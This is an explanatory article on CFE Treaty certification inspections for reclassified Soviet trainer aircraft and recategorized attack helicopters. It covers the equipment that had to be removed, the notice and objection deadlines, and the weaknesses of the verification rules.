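# Certification inspections for reclassified aircraft and recategorized helicopters under the CFE Treaty

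## The CFE Treaty and the two ways to take armed aircraft out of its limits

A certification inspection was a visit by foreign inspectors to a site where a state presented trainer aircraft or helicopters as free of certain weapon equipment. The inspections were part of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (the CFE Treaty), which 22 states signed on 19 November 1990 and which capped five categories of weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals. A certified aircraft no longer counted against the caps, but it could stay in military service and look much the same from the outside. Inspections were needed because someone counting aircraft at an airfield or in a satellite photograph will struggle to tell an armed two-seater from a disarmed one if most of the difference lies in the cockpit and behind access panels.

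For most other weapons, the negotiators had avoided this problem by counting types, so an inspector needed only to recognize the type. The US government's article-by-article analysis of the treaty, which the Federation of American Scientists keeps online, calls this the "type rule". Every model and version of a listed type counted unless the treaty provided otherwise. For example, the treaty exempted one variant of the BTR-40, a Soviet armored personnel carrier, by name. Every other variant counted, even one that could no longer do a personnel carrier's job.

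Two procedures were exceptions to this. Reclassification turned a combat-capable trainer aircraft into an unarmed trainer, and recategorization turned a multi-purpose attack helicopter into a combat support helicopter. In both cases, whether an individual aircraft counted toward the limits depended on the equipment inside it, so inspectors had to be able to look inside.

### The ceilings and the reduction period

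The signatories formed two groups, the 16 members of NATO and the 6 remaining members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. Their declared aim, in the treaty text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, was to balance forces at lower levels and, above all, to end the capability for surprise attack and large-scale offensives in Europe. The limits applied to the parties' land territory in Europe, including islands, so for the United States and Canada they covered only forces stationed on allies' territory. The treaty no longer restrains anyone. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023, and NATO's members then suspended theirs. Simonet (2025), a former French adviser on the treaty, titled a paper *The CFE Treaty Is Dead*.

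Each group could keep 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. On the ground, its ceilings were 30,000 armored combat vehicles and 20,000 each of battle tanks and artillery pieces. These five categories are the treaty-limited equipment. To restrain the largest military power in each group, the treaty also barred any single state from holding more than 5,150 combat aircraft or 1,500 attack helicopters, about three quarters of its group's allowance. Ground weapons also had lower limits for particular zones, while the limits on aircraft and helicopters applied only to the whole area from Portugal to the Urals.

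States had 40 months from the treaty's entry into force to reduce their holdings to these levels. Inspectors could check the parties' opening declarations in the first 120 days, and three years of reductions followed. A state had to complete 25 percent of its required cuts in each category within 16 months, 60 percent within 28 months and all of them within 40 months.

"Reduction" under the treaty meant removing surplus aircraft by a method allowed for their category, so simply storing them did not count. For combat aircraft, the methods were destruction, static display, use as a ground training aid and, for a few trainer models, reclassification. A state could use the first three for any attack helicopter, but it could recategorize only multi-purpose ones. Reclassification and recategorization were the only methods that left the owner with an aircraft that could still fly.

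### Seven trainer models

Some trainers counted because air forces commonly train pilots for a fighter on a two-seat version of it, which may also be able to carry weapons. NATO's negotiators wanted a broad definition from the start. In a written answer in Hansard (1989), the record of the British Parliament, the minister William Waldegrave gave the wording they had proposed that July, which included land-based variants of a combat type that had since acquired some other military function. The final treaty likewise covered versions for other military functions, such as reconnaissance. It excluded "primary trainers", meaning aircraft built for basic flying lessons with at most a limited armament for practice, but a two-seat MiG-21 was not a primary trainer, so it counted. Kelley (1993), in *Methodology for Examining Effects of Arms Control Reduction on Tactical Air Forces*, a note for the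 research institute RAND, had suggested a compromise under which each side could exclude some basic trainers, and the final treaty adopted that part.

The Federation of American Scientists' copy of the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reclassification of Specific Models or Versions* lists seven eligible models, all Soviet designs: the Su-15U, Su-17U, MiG-15U, MiG-21U, MiG-23U, MiG-25U and UIL-28. This list was final, unlike the treaty's general lists of weapon types, which the parties expected to update as new equipment came into service. Each state could reclassify at most 550 aircraft, of which no more than 130 could be MiG-25Us, and had to finish within the 40 months. Each aircraft counted as a combat aircraft until it was certified.

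The cap of 550 reclassified trainers per state made the concession substantial but limited. For the Soviet Union, it equaled a little over a tenth of the 5,150 combat aircraft that a single state could hold. Even if every reclassified trainer had secretly kept its weapons, no state could have had an excess of more than 550 old two-seaters, so the negotiators did not have to rely on inspections to prevent a larger one.

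Some aircraft on the list had never carried weapons, electronic warfare systems or reconnaissance systems. They counted toward the limits because of their model, and their owner could remove them from the count by certification alone. All others first had to undergo what the protocol calls "total disarming", which covered all three kinds of equipment.

The treaty does not define "combat-capable trainer". According to the US analysis, the negotiators generally understood that two-cockpit versions of single-cockpit aircraft could be candidates, and then bargained over which aircraft to name. Many Western aircraft might have qualified on that basis, but none is on the list. The reason, according to the analysis in the Federation of American Scientists collection, is that NATO air forces generally trained their pilots on two-seat versions of modern fighters such as the F-16. These were fully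 capable of combat, and their owners thought them too valuable to disarm and use only for training. The eastern trainers were versions of older aircraft with limited combat value, so their owners gave up less by disarming them.

There was probably a second reason. As Kelley notes, the final treaty did not require NATO to reduce its combat aircraft at all. An alliance already below its ceiling gains nothing from taking trainers out of the count. So the trainer route was in form a right of every party and in practice an arrangement for one side, with the other side as its inspectors. (Germany was a partial exception, since it may have inherited some of the listed models from East Germany at unification in October 1990.)

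### Multi-purpose helicopters, but not specialized ones

The treaty classified armed helicopters by whether they could fire guided weapons or only unguided ones. It defined an attack helicopter as one that could fire guided weapons at armor, other ground targets or aircraft, and that had an integrated fire control and aiming system for them. Attack helicopters included specialized attack helicopters, designed primarily to fire guided weapons, and multi-purpose attack helicopters, which had several military functions and were also equipped to fire guided weapons.

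Only multi-purpose attack helicopters could be recategorized. Under the Federation of American Scientists' text of the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Categorisation of Combat Helicopters*, all models of a specialized type counted toward the limits, even if the owner removed equipment. The Soviet Union obtained one exception, which let it hold up to 100 Mi-24R and Mi-24K helicopters without counting them. These were versions of the Mi-24 gunship equipped for reconnaissance, spotting, or chemical, biological and radiological sampling. Any beyond 100 counted as specialized attack helicopters regardless of their equipment.

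The distinction makes sense because a transport helicopter still has an obvious use without its missile equipment. A gunship is designed to attack, so the natural thing to do with one without missiles is to put them back. The protocol does not contain this argument in these terms, but the definitions follow it closely. They classified specialized helicopters by the purpose of their design and the rest by their present equipment.

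The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis* of the helicopter rules states that recategorization was meant to remove only guided weapons. The resulting combat support helicopter could still carry guns, cannons, unguided rockets and bombs. This standard was weaker than the one for trainers, which had to lose every kind of weapon system. The helicopter protocol also has no counterpart to the trainers' cap of 550 or closed list of models, and it sets no closing date of its own.

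The treaty also let states keep some helicopters outside its limits without certification. Some types, among them the Soviet Mi-8/Mi-17 and the British Wessex, were on both the list of multi-purpose attack helicopters and the list of combat support helicopters. A state with such a type could assign each helicopter to one of the two categories in its regular data declarations, depending on whether it had the guided-weapon equipment. The United States interpreted "categorize" to mean simply "declare". A helicopter declared as combat support from the beginning never needed certification, because it had never counted toward the limits. Only later inspections could check such a declaration.

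A cruder version of the same idea applied to armored vehicles. The Soviet Union used most of its MT-LBs, a tracked armored vehicle, to tow anti-tank guns, and did not want the treaty to cover them. As a compromise, it could take MT-LBs out of the count by removing the infantry seats on the left side and welding ammunition racks to the side and floor at six or more points. It could do this anywhere, without a certification procedure. When it signed, it reported that 8,900 of its 10,200 MT-LBs were already in that state, many times more than the number of aircraft the trainer route allowed. But an inspector can see that seats are missing by looking through an open hatch, and can hardly check for a missing fire control unit that way.

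### Four kinds of inspection

The *Protocol on Inspection*, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, sets out four kinds of inspection, with different rules on whether the inspected state could refuse one and how many it had to accept.

| Inspection | What the inspectors visited | Right to refuse | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared site | A unit or facility holding treaty-limited equipment (an "object of verification") | No | Yes |
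| Challenge | An area of up to 65 square kilometers outside the declared sites | Yes | Yes |
| Certification | Trainers or helicopters presented as lacking the listed components | No | No |
| Reduction | Destruction and other reduction work at a notified site | No | No, except for checks on tanks and armored vehicles after final conversion to civilian use |

Certification and reduction inspections look alike in the table because in both cases a state was asking the others to stop counting some of its equipment and could not limit their opportunities to inspect. According to the American commentary, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*, reduction inspectors could watch the process, but certification inspectors could examine only the result.

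The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis* of the reduction rules explains that a state destroying a fighter had to preclude its further use or restoration for military purposes. The state had to bring at least the fuselage to a reduction site as a single assembly, so that it could not pass off parts from derelict aircraft as a working one. It then cut the fuselage apart or crushed it. Inspectors could arrive at any time during a notified period of 30 to 90 days, stay to the end and observe every procedure. They could record serial numbers or mark the aircraft beforehand, then check the remains for the same numbers or marks. The remains had to stay available for at least three days after the period ended, unless the inspectors finished with them sooner.

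A trainer being reclassified went through none of this. The state that owned it disarmed it without foreign inspectors watching, using any technical means, and then brought it to a certification site. According to the US analysis, the negotiators chose the term "certification site" so that states would not have to declare these places as reduction sites. A reduction site was an object of verification, and a state could carry out reductions at no more than 20 of them at once.

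The contrast has some exceptions. A state could destroy up to 200 combat aircraft away from the reduction sites by shooting them down as target drones, then send the other parties documentary evidence. When a state rebuilt tanks as civilian vehicles, inspectors could watch the initial cutting but saw the final conversion only once it was complete. Inspectors therefore had to judge finished products in other cases too, but certification was the one in which the product was still a military aircraft.

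Inspectors did not see the disarming work, but they could check what the aircraft contained afterwards if the owner had to open it up. Watching is more valuable for destruction, because it ties the wreck to a real aircraft. The certification rules therefore gave inspectors at a certification site the right to enter the cockpit and interior for an "internal inspection", which the owner could not refuse. On an ordinary visit to an air base, they could approach most equipment only as closely as they needed to confirm its number and type. The right to an internal inspection still applied if they came across a reclassified trainer or a combat support helicopter of a listed multi-purpose type at an air base years later.

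## What had to be removed from trainers and helicopters

Section III of each protocol lists the equipment an owner had to remove. The trainer list is longer because the treaty's definition of combat aircraft covered aircraft with any kind of weapon, as well as reconnaissance and electronic warfare versions, while its definition of attack helicopters depended on guided weapons. The table summarizes both lists from the British edition of the text, the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993).

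| | Trainers | Helicopters |
|---|---|---|
| Intended result | No further use of any weapon, electronic warfare or reconnaissance system | No further use of guided weapons |
| Attachments to remove | Special hardpoints, launching devices and mounting areas for any weapon | Special hardpoints and launching devices for guided weapons |
| Controls to remove | Units and panels for selecting, arming and firing or launching weapons | Integrated fire control systems for guided weapons |
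| Aiming equipment to remove | Aiming and guidance units, unless integral to navigation and flight control | Integrated aiming systems for guided weapons |
| Other equipment to remove | Electronic warfare and reconnaissance units, panels and antennas | None |
| Wiring | Remove it or, if that is not technically practicable, cut out accessible sections | Remove it with the fire control and aiming systems |

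### Total disarming of trainers

A hardpoint is a reinforced place on a wing or fuselage for attaching a load. Owners had to remove hardpoints made specially for weapons, but they could keep general-purpose ones, which can also hold a fuel tank. An inspector who saw an attachment point under a reclassified trainer's wing therefore could not conclude that the owner had broken the rules.

The weapon control system lets the pilot operate the aircraft's weapons. Without its panels and units, a trainer might still carry a bomb under its wing, but the pilot would have no normal means of dropping it. The protocol was meant to rule out "any type of weapon system", and the treaty's definition of combat aircraft was just as open-ended, ending with "other weapons of destruction". According to the analysis sent to the US Senate with the White House's *Letter of Transmittal* (1991), that phrase includes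 future weapons that fire no projectile.

Aiming and guidance equipment could stay if it was integral to navigation and flight control. Some such exception was necessary because a trainer still has to navigate and fly safely. But the protocol does not define "integral", so an owner could argue for keeping a unit used for both navigation and bomb aiming. This was probably a small problem for a design as old as the MiG-15U, but it would be a large one for a modern fighter, in which the same computers and displays serve both purposes.

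The list included reconnaissance cameras and electronic warfare equipment, which jams or deceives an enemy's radars and radios, as well as weapons in the ordinary sense. If it had covered only weapons, an owner could have taken a trainer out of the count and used it as a jamming aircraft.

The strict trainer list fits a dispute that ran through the negotiations. According to an official US history, *Anatomy of the CFE Treaty*, NATO wanted to define combat aircraft by capability, counting anything that could fly and deliver munitions. The Eastern states wanted to define them by mission and exclude defensive interceptors and combat aircraft that served as trainers. NATO's negotiators feared that this would create a legal way to hide combat aircraft. The history does not connect this dispute to total disarming, but the procedure looks like a compromise. Some trainers could leave the count, as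 the East wished, but only after losing the capability that worried NATO.

### Why helicopters could keep their guns

The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Helicopter Recategorization* states that conversion was not meant to produce unarmed helicopters. A combat support helicopter could keep its guns and unguided weapons for self-defense and area suppression.

Requiring states to remove every weapon from a converted helicopter would have been inconsistent, because they could own any number of helicopters built for combat support, including ones with guns, without using up their allowance. A converted helicopter would have faced a stricter rule than a factory-built one with the same capability.

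The treaty probably drew the line at guided weapons because it was mainly concerned with large-scale offensives. A crew with guided missiles can destroy individual tanks from a distance. Unguided rockets are much less suited to this but still dangerous to troops and light vehicles, so the line left a good deal of firepower outside the limits.

The helicopter rule was narrow in scope but strict. The treaty defined an attack helicopter as having both guided weapons and a fire control system for them. Read literally, this would have let an owner escape the definition by removing the fire control system but keeping the missile launchers. The protocol prevented this by requiring conversion if a helicopter had any of the listed features. A state that owned both attack and combat support versions of a type also had to declare any helicopter of that type with even one listed feature as an attack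 helicopter.

### Hardpoints and wiring that could not come out

Some special hardpoints are part of the aircraft's structure, and removing them could weaken the wing or fuselage. Both protocols let the owner leave these in place if it made them unusable for the prohibited equipment. The same rule applied to special elements of a general-purpose hardpoint, such as a fitting that only a weapon uses. The rest of the hardpoint could stay in working order.

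A converted helicopter could keep more of its equipment than a trainer could. If a hardpoint could hold either a rocket pod or a guided missile, the owner had to disable only the elements used solely for guided weapons. The helicopter could then fly with rocket pods on hardpoints that had once carried missiles, and might look little different from the outside.

Wiring may run through parts of an aircraft that mechanics cannot reach without taking it apart. Under the Federation of American Scientists' text of the protocol, the owner of a trainer had to remove the wiring of the weapon, electronic warfare and reconnaissance circuits, but where removal was "not technically practicable" could instead cut out sections in accessible areas. The protocol does not name anyone to decide what was practicable, so the owner made the first judgment. Cutting out a section is better than making a single cut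 because it leaves a gap that an inspector can see, but a mechanic can also repair a gap more easily when it is in an accessible place.

The helicopter protocol has no such alternative. In the Federation of American Scientists' copy, the owner had to remove all integrated fire control and aiming systems for guided weapons, "including wiring". Taken literally, this rule was stricter than the trainer rule but applied to fewer wires. A converted helicopter still needed working circuits for its guns and rockets, and the rule gave no guidance on whether a circuit could stay if it also served the missile system. The owner and the inspectors would have had to decide that themselves.

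### The information package

An inspector who finds an empty space behind a panel may not know what used to be there, or whether the important component was somewhere else. The protocols dealt with this by making owners describe the equipment in advance. At least 42 days before disarming the first trainer of each model or version, the owner had to send all other parties:

- a basic block diagram of the weapon, electronic warfare and reconnaissance systems, showing the major components, what they did and how they connected;
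- a general description of the disarming process, with a list of the components to be removed;
- a photograph of each of those components in its position in the aircraft, and another of the same position after removal.

According to the part of the US government's analysis that begins with *Article XXII*, the package was meant to let other states judge in advance whether the planned disarming was adequate and to make the later inspection easier.

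In the advance check, a state could compare the diagram with the list of components. If the diagram showed a weapon-aiming computer that was not on the list, the state could ask why before the owner disarmed any aircraft. On site, inspectors used the photographs to see where to look and what they should find there. If a position matched its "before" photograph, the component was still in place.

The package was a limited reference because the owner prepared it and the diagram only had to show major components. If the owner had left a component out of the diagram, the list and the photographs, inspectors would have had no hint from the package that it existed. Some of the other parties may have known the aircraft well enough to notice, especially Germany if it had inherited the same models from East Germany. The package also described a model, and individual aircraft may have differed from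 it after years of repairs and upgrades. Other states could object during the 42 days, but they could not stop the work.

The protocol also set no size, scale or lighting for the photographs of components, although a small box in a dark equipment bay is harder to recognize than a whole aircraft. The treaty was more exact about ordinary identification photographs, which had to be black and white, measure 13 by 18 centimeters and include a gauge marked in half-meter sections. The equipment had to fill at least 80 percent of the picture in height or width.

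The owner had to supply photographs of the empty positions 42 days before it disarmed the first aircraft of the model. To take them, it must already have removed the components from at least one aircraft, perhaps in a trial. The protocol does not explain how this fits with the deadline. If the owner put the components back after such a trial, it would have practiced rearming as well as disarming.

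For helicopters, the package covered only guided-weapon equipment. A state normally had to provide it 42 days before converting its first helicopter of a type. But a state that declared both multi-purpose attack helicopters and combat support helicopters of the same type had to provide it when the treaty entered into force. Such a state had helicopters outside the limits from the first day and might never convert any, so a deadline based only on conversion could have left inspectors with two nearly identical groups of helicopters and no reference for telling them apart.

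### Certification alone

Certification alone, the route for trainers that had nothing to remove, was open to multi-purpose attack helicopters as well.

The US analysis describes the trainers that could be certified without disarming as models or versions that had never been armed. The protocol's test, however, is whether an individual aircraft has any of the listed components at the time of certification, so a trainer stripped years earlier could also qualify. Both aircraft would be unarmed when certified, so the difference matters little for the count, but the stripped trainer poses a greater risk of rearming because its owner may still have the parts.

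There could be no "before" photograph of an aircraft that never had weapon equipment. For the first certification of an aircraft that needed no disarming, the trainer protocol therefore required the owner to provide the information package for an armed model or version of the same aircraft type. Inspectors could then see where the components would have been and check those places.

The helicopter protocol has no matching clause. A state could declare a helicopter as a multi-purpose attack helicopter even if it had no guided-weapon equipment, and could later recategorize it by certification alone. If that state converted no helicopters of the type and had not declared both versions when the treaty entered into force, neither deadline for the package would have applied. Inspectors would then have had to rely on their own knowledge of the type. This was probably rare, because a state gains little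 by counting an unarmed helicopter as an attack helicopter.

### How hard it was to rearm

Both protocols specified the required result and let the owner choose the technical means. The owner could cut out a weapon control panel with a torch, or unscrew it, label it and store it. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Reduction* describes a similar freedom for destruction, where a state could use plastic explosive or TNT as long as the result met the standard. The choice of method is harmless for a tank, which is wrecked either way, but careful removal from a trainer leaves a working component as well as the same empty space that careless removal would leave.

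The removal provisions do not require the owner to destroy that component or report where it goes. The treaty's general rules on reduction, set out in the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (1990), also allowed a state to "remove, retain and use" parts that were not themselves subject to reduction. The only part of a combat aircraft subject to reduction was the fuselage. For attack helicopters, it was the fuselage including the area where the transmission is mounted. Several states had insisted on a right to salvage even the wings of aircraft they destroyed.

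An owner that followed Section III had the better argument that it could keep the weapon parts it removed. Another state could have objected to complete sets of these parts being stored beside disarmed trainers by citing the general rule against restoring reduced equipment for military use, which the US analysis calls a critical provision, particularly for doubtful cases. But that rule cannot have applied literally to reclassification or recategorization, because the aircraft stayed in military use. The protocol containing the rule also treated any one of the agreed procedures as sufficient, including those for trainers and helicopters.

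The Joint Consultative Group, the body of all treaty parties in Vienna, could approve additional reduction procedures. A 1994 decision added the T-34 tank to the vehicles that states could convert to civilian use, but it did not concern parts removed from aircraft (Joint Consultative Group, 1994). The argument that the owner had a right to keep those parts therefore rests on the treaty text.

Elsewhere, the negotiators did write rules against refitting. A state that put a tank or aircraft on static display had to either remove the engine and damage its mounts so that it could not go back in, or fill the engine compartment with concrete or resin. When a state destroyed artillery, it had to disable the breech as well as the barrel, because a spare barrel would have restored some guns.

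A reclassified trainer had to remain airworthy, which ruled out most of the damage that would have made rearming difficult. The closest comparison is with combat aircraft converted into ground training aids, which the negotiators wanted never to fly again. One permitted method of conversion began, much like reclassification, with the removal of all armament and armament systems equipment. The owner also had to remove the tail fin, mutilate its mounting points and fill all but one of the fuel tanks with concrete or resin.

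The main obstacles to rearming were the disabled hardpoints and the missing wiring. Mechanics can reinstall a stored control unit fairly easily if its mounting and connectors are still there. Repairing a few cut sections of wiring takes longer, and running new cables through an airframe takes longer still. Neither protocol set a minimum time or cost for reversing the work, so the difficulty varied with the aircraft and how thoroughly its owner had disarmed it.

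When the treaty was signed, the Eastern group declared 8,372 combat aircraft, 1,572 more than its ceiling. The 550 trainers that a single state could reclassify equaled about a third of that excess, so secretly rearming them could have undone a noticeable part of the reductions, though only with old aircraft. There was less incentive to rearm helicopters, because both groups already had fewer attack helicopters than the 2,000 they were allowed.

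In addition to the removal of parts, the helicopter protocol required every recategorized helicopter to bear its original manufacturer's serial number, permanently stamped into a main structural member of the airframe. Armed and converted helicopters of the same type could serve side by side, and the number let an inspector identify which ones the owner had certified. The trainer protocol has no stamping rule, although owners had to report the serial numbers of certified trainers as well.

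## Notices, deadlines and the moment an item left the count

A state that had removed the combat equipment from ten MiG-23U trainers, for example, could not yet subtract them from its total of combat aircraft. It first had to announce the certification, hold it at the announced place, report that it had finished, and wait to see whether any other state objected. Helicopters went through the same steps, because the protocols for both rely on the same section of the Protocol on Inspection.

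Under the trainer protocol, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, each state had to tell the others, by the time the treaty entered into force, how many trainer aircraft of each model it intended to disarm and certify, and how many it intended only to certify. The part of the US analysis that begins with *Article XXII* notes that the two figures together could not exceed 550. The helicopter protocol did not require such a forecast.

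### The notice before certification

The owner had to send all other parties a notice with eight items at least 15 days before certifying the ten trainers. The Protocol on Inspection, in the Federation of American Scientists' copy, lists the items without explaining them, but most have an obvious use.

| Item in the notice | What other states could do with it |
|---|---|
| Certification site, with geographic coordinates | Find the site and confirm that it lay inside the treaty's area, as both protocols required |
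| Scheduled dates | Check that they had the full 15 days, and later compare the plan with the actual dates |
| Estimated number and type, model or version | Check that the models were eligible, keep a running total and decide how many inspectors to send |
| Manufacturer's serial number of each aircraft | Confirm that the aircraft at the site were the ones the owner had announced |
| Unit or location the aircraft came from | Look for a matching fall in that unit's declared holdings |
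| Unit or location the aircraft would go to | Know where to find them on later inspections |
| Point of entry for inspectors | Plan the journey |
| Date and time by which inspectors had to arrive there | Work out the last moment for announcing a visit |

The serial numbers in the notices probably did the most to prevent cheating. Inspectors could compare the number on the airframe with the number in the notice, and any state that kept the old notices could spot a number that appeared twice. Otherwise, an owner could have disarmed one trainer and presented it at several certifications, taking another aircraft off the count each time.

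Because the notice listed each aircraft's serial number, the owner also could not easily add another trainer at the last minute. It had to give only an "estimated" number of aircraft, perhaps so that one could drop out with a mechanical fault.

A state that planned to destroy aircraft had to announce only their estimated number and type. It recorded the serial numbers in a register at the reduction site, where inspectors could read them. This difference makes sense because destroyed aircraft did not have to be identified later. A certified trainer might fly for years alongside armed aircraft of the same model, so even states that had not sent inspectors needed its serial number to identify it.

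Other states could compare the past and future units in the notice with the treaty's regular data exchanges, in which states declared how many aircraft of each type their units held. If the ten trainers came from a regiment that had declared twelve, its next declaration should have listed two. If it still listed twelve, the regiment had either received replacements or never given up the aircraft, and other states could ask which. The receiving unit also had to report the certified trainers, because they stayed in the data exchanges even though they no longer counted.

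### Eleven days to decide on a visit

A state that wanted to inspect the batch had to notify the owner at least 96 hours before its team reached the point of entry. The message gave the time and means of arrival, the inspectors' names and passport numbers, and the languages they would use. It also had to refer to the owner's notice, so the owner knew which certification the team was coming to see.

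Declared site and challenge inspections, by contrast, required only 36 hours' notice, and the team named the site only after entering the country. Surprise was useful there because the inspected state might otherwise have hidden surplus equipment. It was much less useful at a certification, where the owner had chosen the place, the dates and the aircraft. An owner that used the four days' notice to remove a forgotten launching device was only doing what the treaty required.

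The owner had to acknowledge the message within three hours and immediately send copies to all other parties. It could not refuse the visit. If it could not receive the team at the planned time, it could move the arrival up to two hours earlier or later, and it had to announce the change within 24 hours of the original message. When the aircraft belonged to forces stationed abroad, such as a Soviet regiment in Poland, the inspecting state had to notify both the owner and the host country.

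The copies mattered because the owner did not have to accept more than one inspection team at a time at each certification site. A second state interested in the same batch could see that a team was already going and ask to add one of its own inspectors, since teams could be multinational. The protocol sets no order of priority for two states that announced separate visits to the same certification.

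If the owner sent its notice exactly 15 days ahead and required inspectors to arrive by the day the certification began, another state had to announce its visit by day 11, counting the notice as day 0. That left about 11 days to study the notice, consult allies, decide whether the batch was worth a trip and choose a team from its list of approved inspectors. This was ample time for a government with inspectors on call, but perhaps not for one that had to find them first.

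The owner could shorten the period, because it set the arrival deadline and the protocol required no minimum interval between the notice and that deadline. If it asked inspectors to arrive by day 8 for a certification on day 15, other states had only four days to decide. A deadline of day 4 would have left them no time, which would have defeated the right to inspect and given them good grounds to object.

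A state could also lose its visit by arriving late. If a team was going to arrive more than six hours late, its notice lapsed. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* adds that the inspecting state then had to give a new notice, again at least 96 hours ahead. A team that missed its arrival on day 15 could not arrive before day 19. If the certification ended on day 17, as in the timeline below, the team would miss it, and the protocol did not oblige the owner to wait. Reduction inspectors were less likely to miss their visit because of a delayed flight, since their arrival period was much longer.

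Inspectors could cover several certifications in one trip. After finishing at one site, a team could go on to another certification site or to a reduction site if its government had also given the 96-hour notice for that site. The team also had to tell its escorts at least 24 hours before it left.

### Completion without inspectors

Within seven days after the certification, the owner had to send all other parties a completion notice listing the number, models and serial numbers of the certified aircraft, the site, the actual dates and the units that would receive the aircraft. Other states could compare this with the first notice. If a trainer appeared only in the first notice, the owner had not certified it and it still counted. The comparison also showed whether the owner had certified any aircraft without telling other states about it beforehand.

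According to the section of the US analysis that opens with *Article VI*, an item was not "taken off the books" until the owner had both completed the procedure and sent the required notice. A fully disarmed trainer therefore still counted as a combat aircraft under the treaty until its owner sent the notice.

The certification was valid even if nobody had inspected it. Each of the other states had 30 days after receiving the completion notice to tell all the parties that it thought there was an "ambiguity" in the process. If none did, the certification stood.

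There is a good case for treating silence as acceptance. When the treaty was signed, 21 other states had the right to inspect each owner's certifications, but none had to. If every certification had needed an inspection, other governments could have delayed the owner's reductions for lack of money or interest, or blocked them by not sending inspectors. Requiring written approval from all 21 would have caused the same problem. Neither protocol limited the number of aircraft in a batch or the number of certifications a state could hold at once, so inspectors might not have been able to attend them all. Under the silence rule, they could concentrate on the batches that looked doubtful.

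A government's silence about a notice was weak evidence that the aircraft was unarmed. The government might have studied the notice and found nothing wrong, or nobody there might have read it. If no inspectors came, the other states had only the owner's word, the paperwork and their own intelligence to go on.

The 96-hour rule made this worse. If inspectors had to arrive by day 15 and no state had announced a visit by day 11, the owner knew four days before the certification began that nobody would inspect this batch. A dishonest owner could have left the trainers armed until day 11 and disarmed them only if a state announced a visit. This would have been risky, because four days might not have been enough to remove the weapon wiring from ten aircraft. The certification procedure itself had no safeguard against this, although later internal inspections at the owner's air bases could have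 exposed it.

### What one objection could do

The protocols do not define "ambiguity". A state only had to consider that one existed, and did not need to have inspected the aircraft or to present evidence. It had to notify all the other parties, not just the owner. The certification then remained incomplete until the matter "is resolved", but the protocols set no deadline for this and name nobody to decide whether the owner's answer was good enough.

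The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Helicopter Recategorization* warned that a state could unilaterally "delay and even prevent" certification by raising an ambiguity and not resolving it. The trainer protocol has the same rule, so the warning applies to trainers too. The analysis added that the parties could take such a case to the Joint Consultative Group "for possible resolution", but the group decided by consensus, so the objecting state could also block a decision there. The White House sent the treaty to the Senate in July 1991, before it entered into force, so the warning was based on the text rather than an actual dispute.

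Formally, then, every party could veto any certification, though for aircraft of this age a veto could do only limited, if real, harm. The owner could keep flying the ten trainers during the dispute, but they continued to count as combat aircraft. If the owner needed the reduction to get under its ceiling, it had to destroy ten other aircraft or give up the trainers by another permitted method.

A state that objected without good reason also had to defend its claim in front of all the other parties, and it could expect the owner to be equally difficult in return. For trainers, however, an Eastern owner could not retaliate in kind against a NATO state, because the NATO states had chosen not to reclassify any aircraft. It could instead have objected to a NATO member's helicopters or made trouble over other parts of the treaty. NATO members' main reason for restraint was probably that they wanted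 the Eastern reductions to go ahead.

A state could also use the procedure to raise an ambiguity without accusing the owner of a violation, for example by asking why a control panel in the "before" photographs was still in the cockpit. If inspectors noticed this during a visit, they could ask their escorts, who had to explain promptly. If the explanation did not settle the matter, the inspection report included the question, the answer and any relevant photographs.

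An entry in the report does not seem to have been enough to stop the certification. The inspecting state still had to notify all other parties within the 30 days. But either side could forward the report to other states, and the Joint Consultative Group was normally supposed to have access to it. A state that had not sent inspectors could therefore object based on what another state's inspectors had found.

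The treaty used a similar rule for combat aircraft that a state shot down as target drones. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Reduction* explains that the negotiators could not agree on a right to inspect this method. Instead, the reduction remained incomplete until the parties had resolved any ambiguities about the aircraft's destruction. There was no comparable objection period for aircraft that a state cut apart at a reduction site, where inspectors could watch. The right to object seems to have partly made up for inspectors not seeing the work. This would explain why it also applied to certification, where they saw the finished aircraft but not the disarming.

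Combining silent acceptance with a possible veto was defensible in an arms control treaty, because wrongly accepting a batch could add armed aircraft above the limit. That was worse than the delay, and perhaps the loss of some old aircraft, that wrongly blocking one would cause. The negotiators could still easily have reduced the risk of abuse by requiring the objecting state to name the aircraft and component in doubt, or by setting a date when an objection lapsed unless the state renewed it with reasons.

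### When the ten trainers stopped counting

The timeline below assumes that the owner gave the minimum 15 days' notice, took until day 17 to certify the batch and used the full seven days for its completion notice. It also assumes that all notices arrived on the day they were sent.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The owner announces the certification |
| 11 | Last day for another state to announce a visit, if inspectors must arrive by day 15 |
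| 15 to 17 | The owner certifies the trainers, with or without inspectors present |
| 24 | Last day for the owner's completion notice |
| 54 | Last day for another state to raise an ambiguity |

The whole process took nearly eight weeks, and more than half of that was the wait for objections. An owner could finish earlier by sending the completion notice on day 17, which made day 47 the last day for objections, but could not shorten the 15-day period or the 30-day wait for objections. The first aircraft of a model also required an additional 42-day wait between the information package and the disarming.

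It is unclear on which of these days the ten trainers left the count. Under the trainer protocol, they remained in it "until" their owner had certified them as unarmed in accordance with the protocol's certification procedures. In ordinary language, that was day 17. But Article VIII of the treaty also required the completion notice, which moves the date to day 24. And the 30-day rule is one of the certification procedures, which points to day 54.

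The 30-day rule could be read to mean that the trainers left the count on day 24. It treats the process as complete when the owner has finished the procedures, "provided that" no state raises an ambiguity within 30 days. On this reading, completion takes effect immediately but is reversed if a state objects within that period. An objection on day 50 would then have put the trainers back into the count after almost four weeks outside it.

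Day 54 is the better answer. It avoids having aircraft leave the count and return to it, and it fits the US reading of the rule. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* puts completion 30 days after the owner's notice, unless a state raises an ambiguity. That is one government's interpretation, but the government had helped to negotiate the text. A cautious owner would have kept the trainers in its total until the 30 days were over. (The protocols count the 30 days from receipt of the notice, while the analysis counts them from when the owner provided it. The difference would have mattered only if a notice was slow to arrive.)

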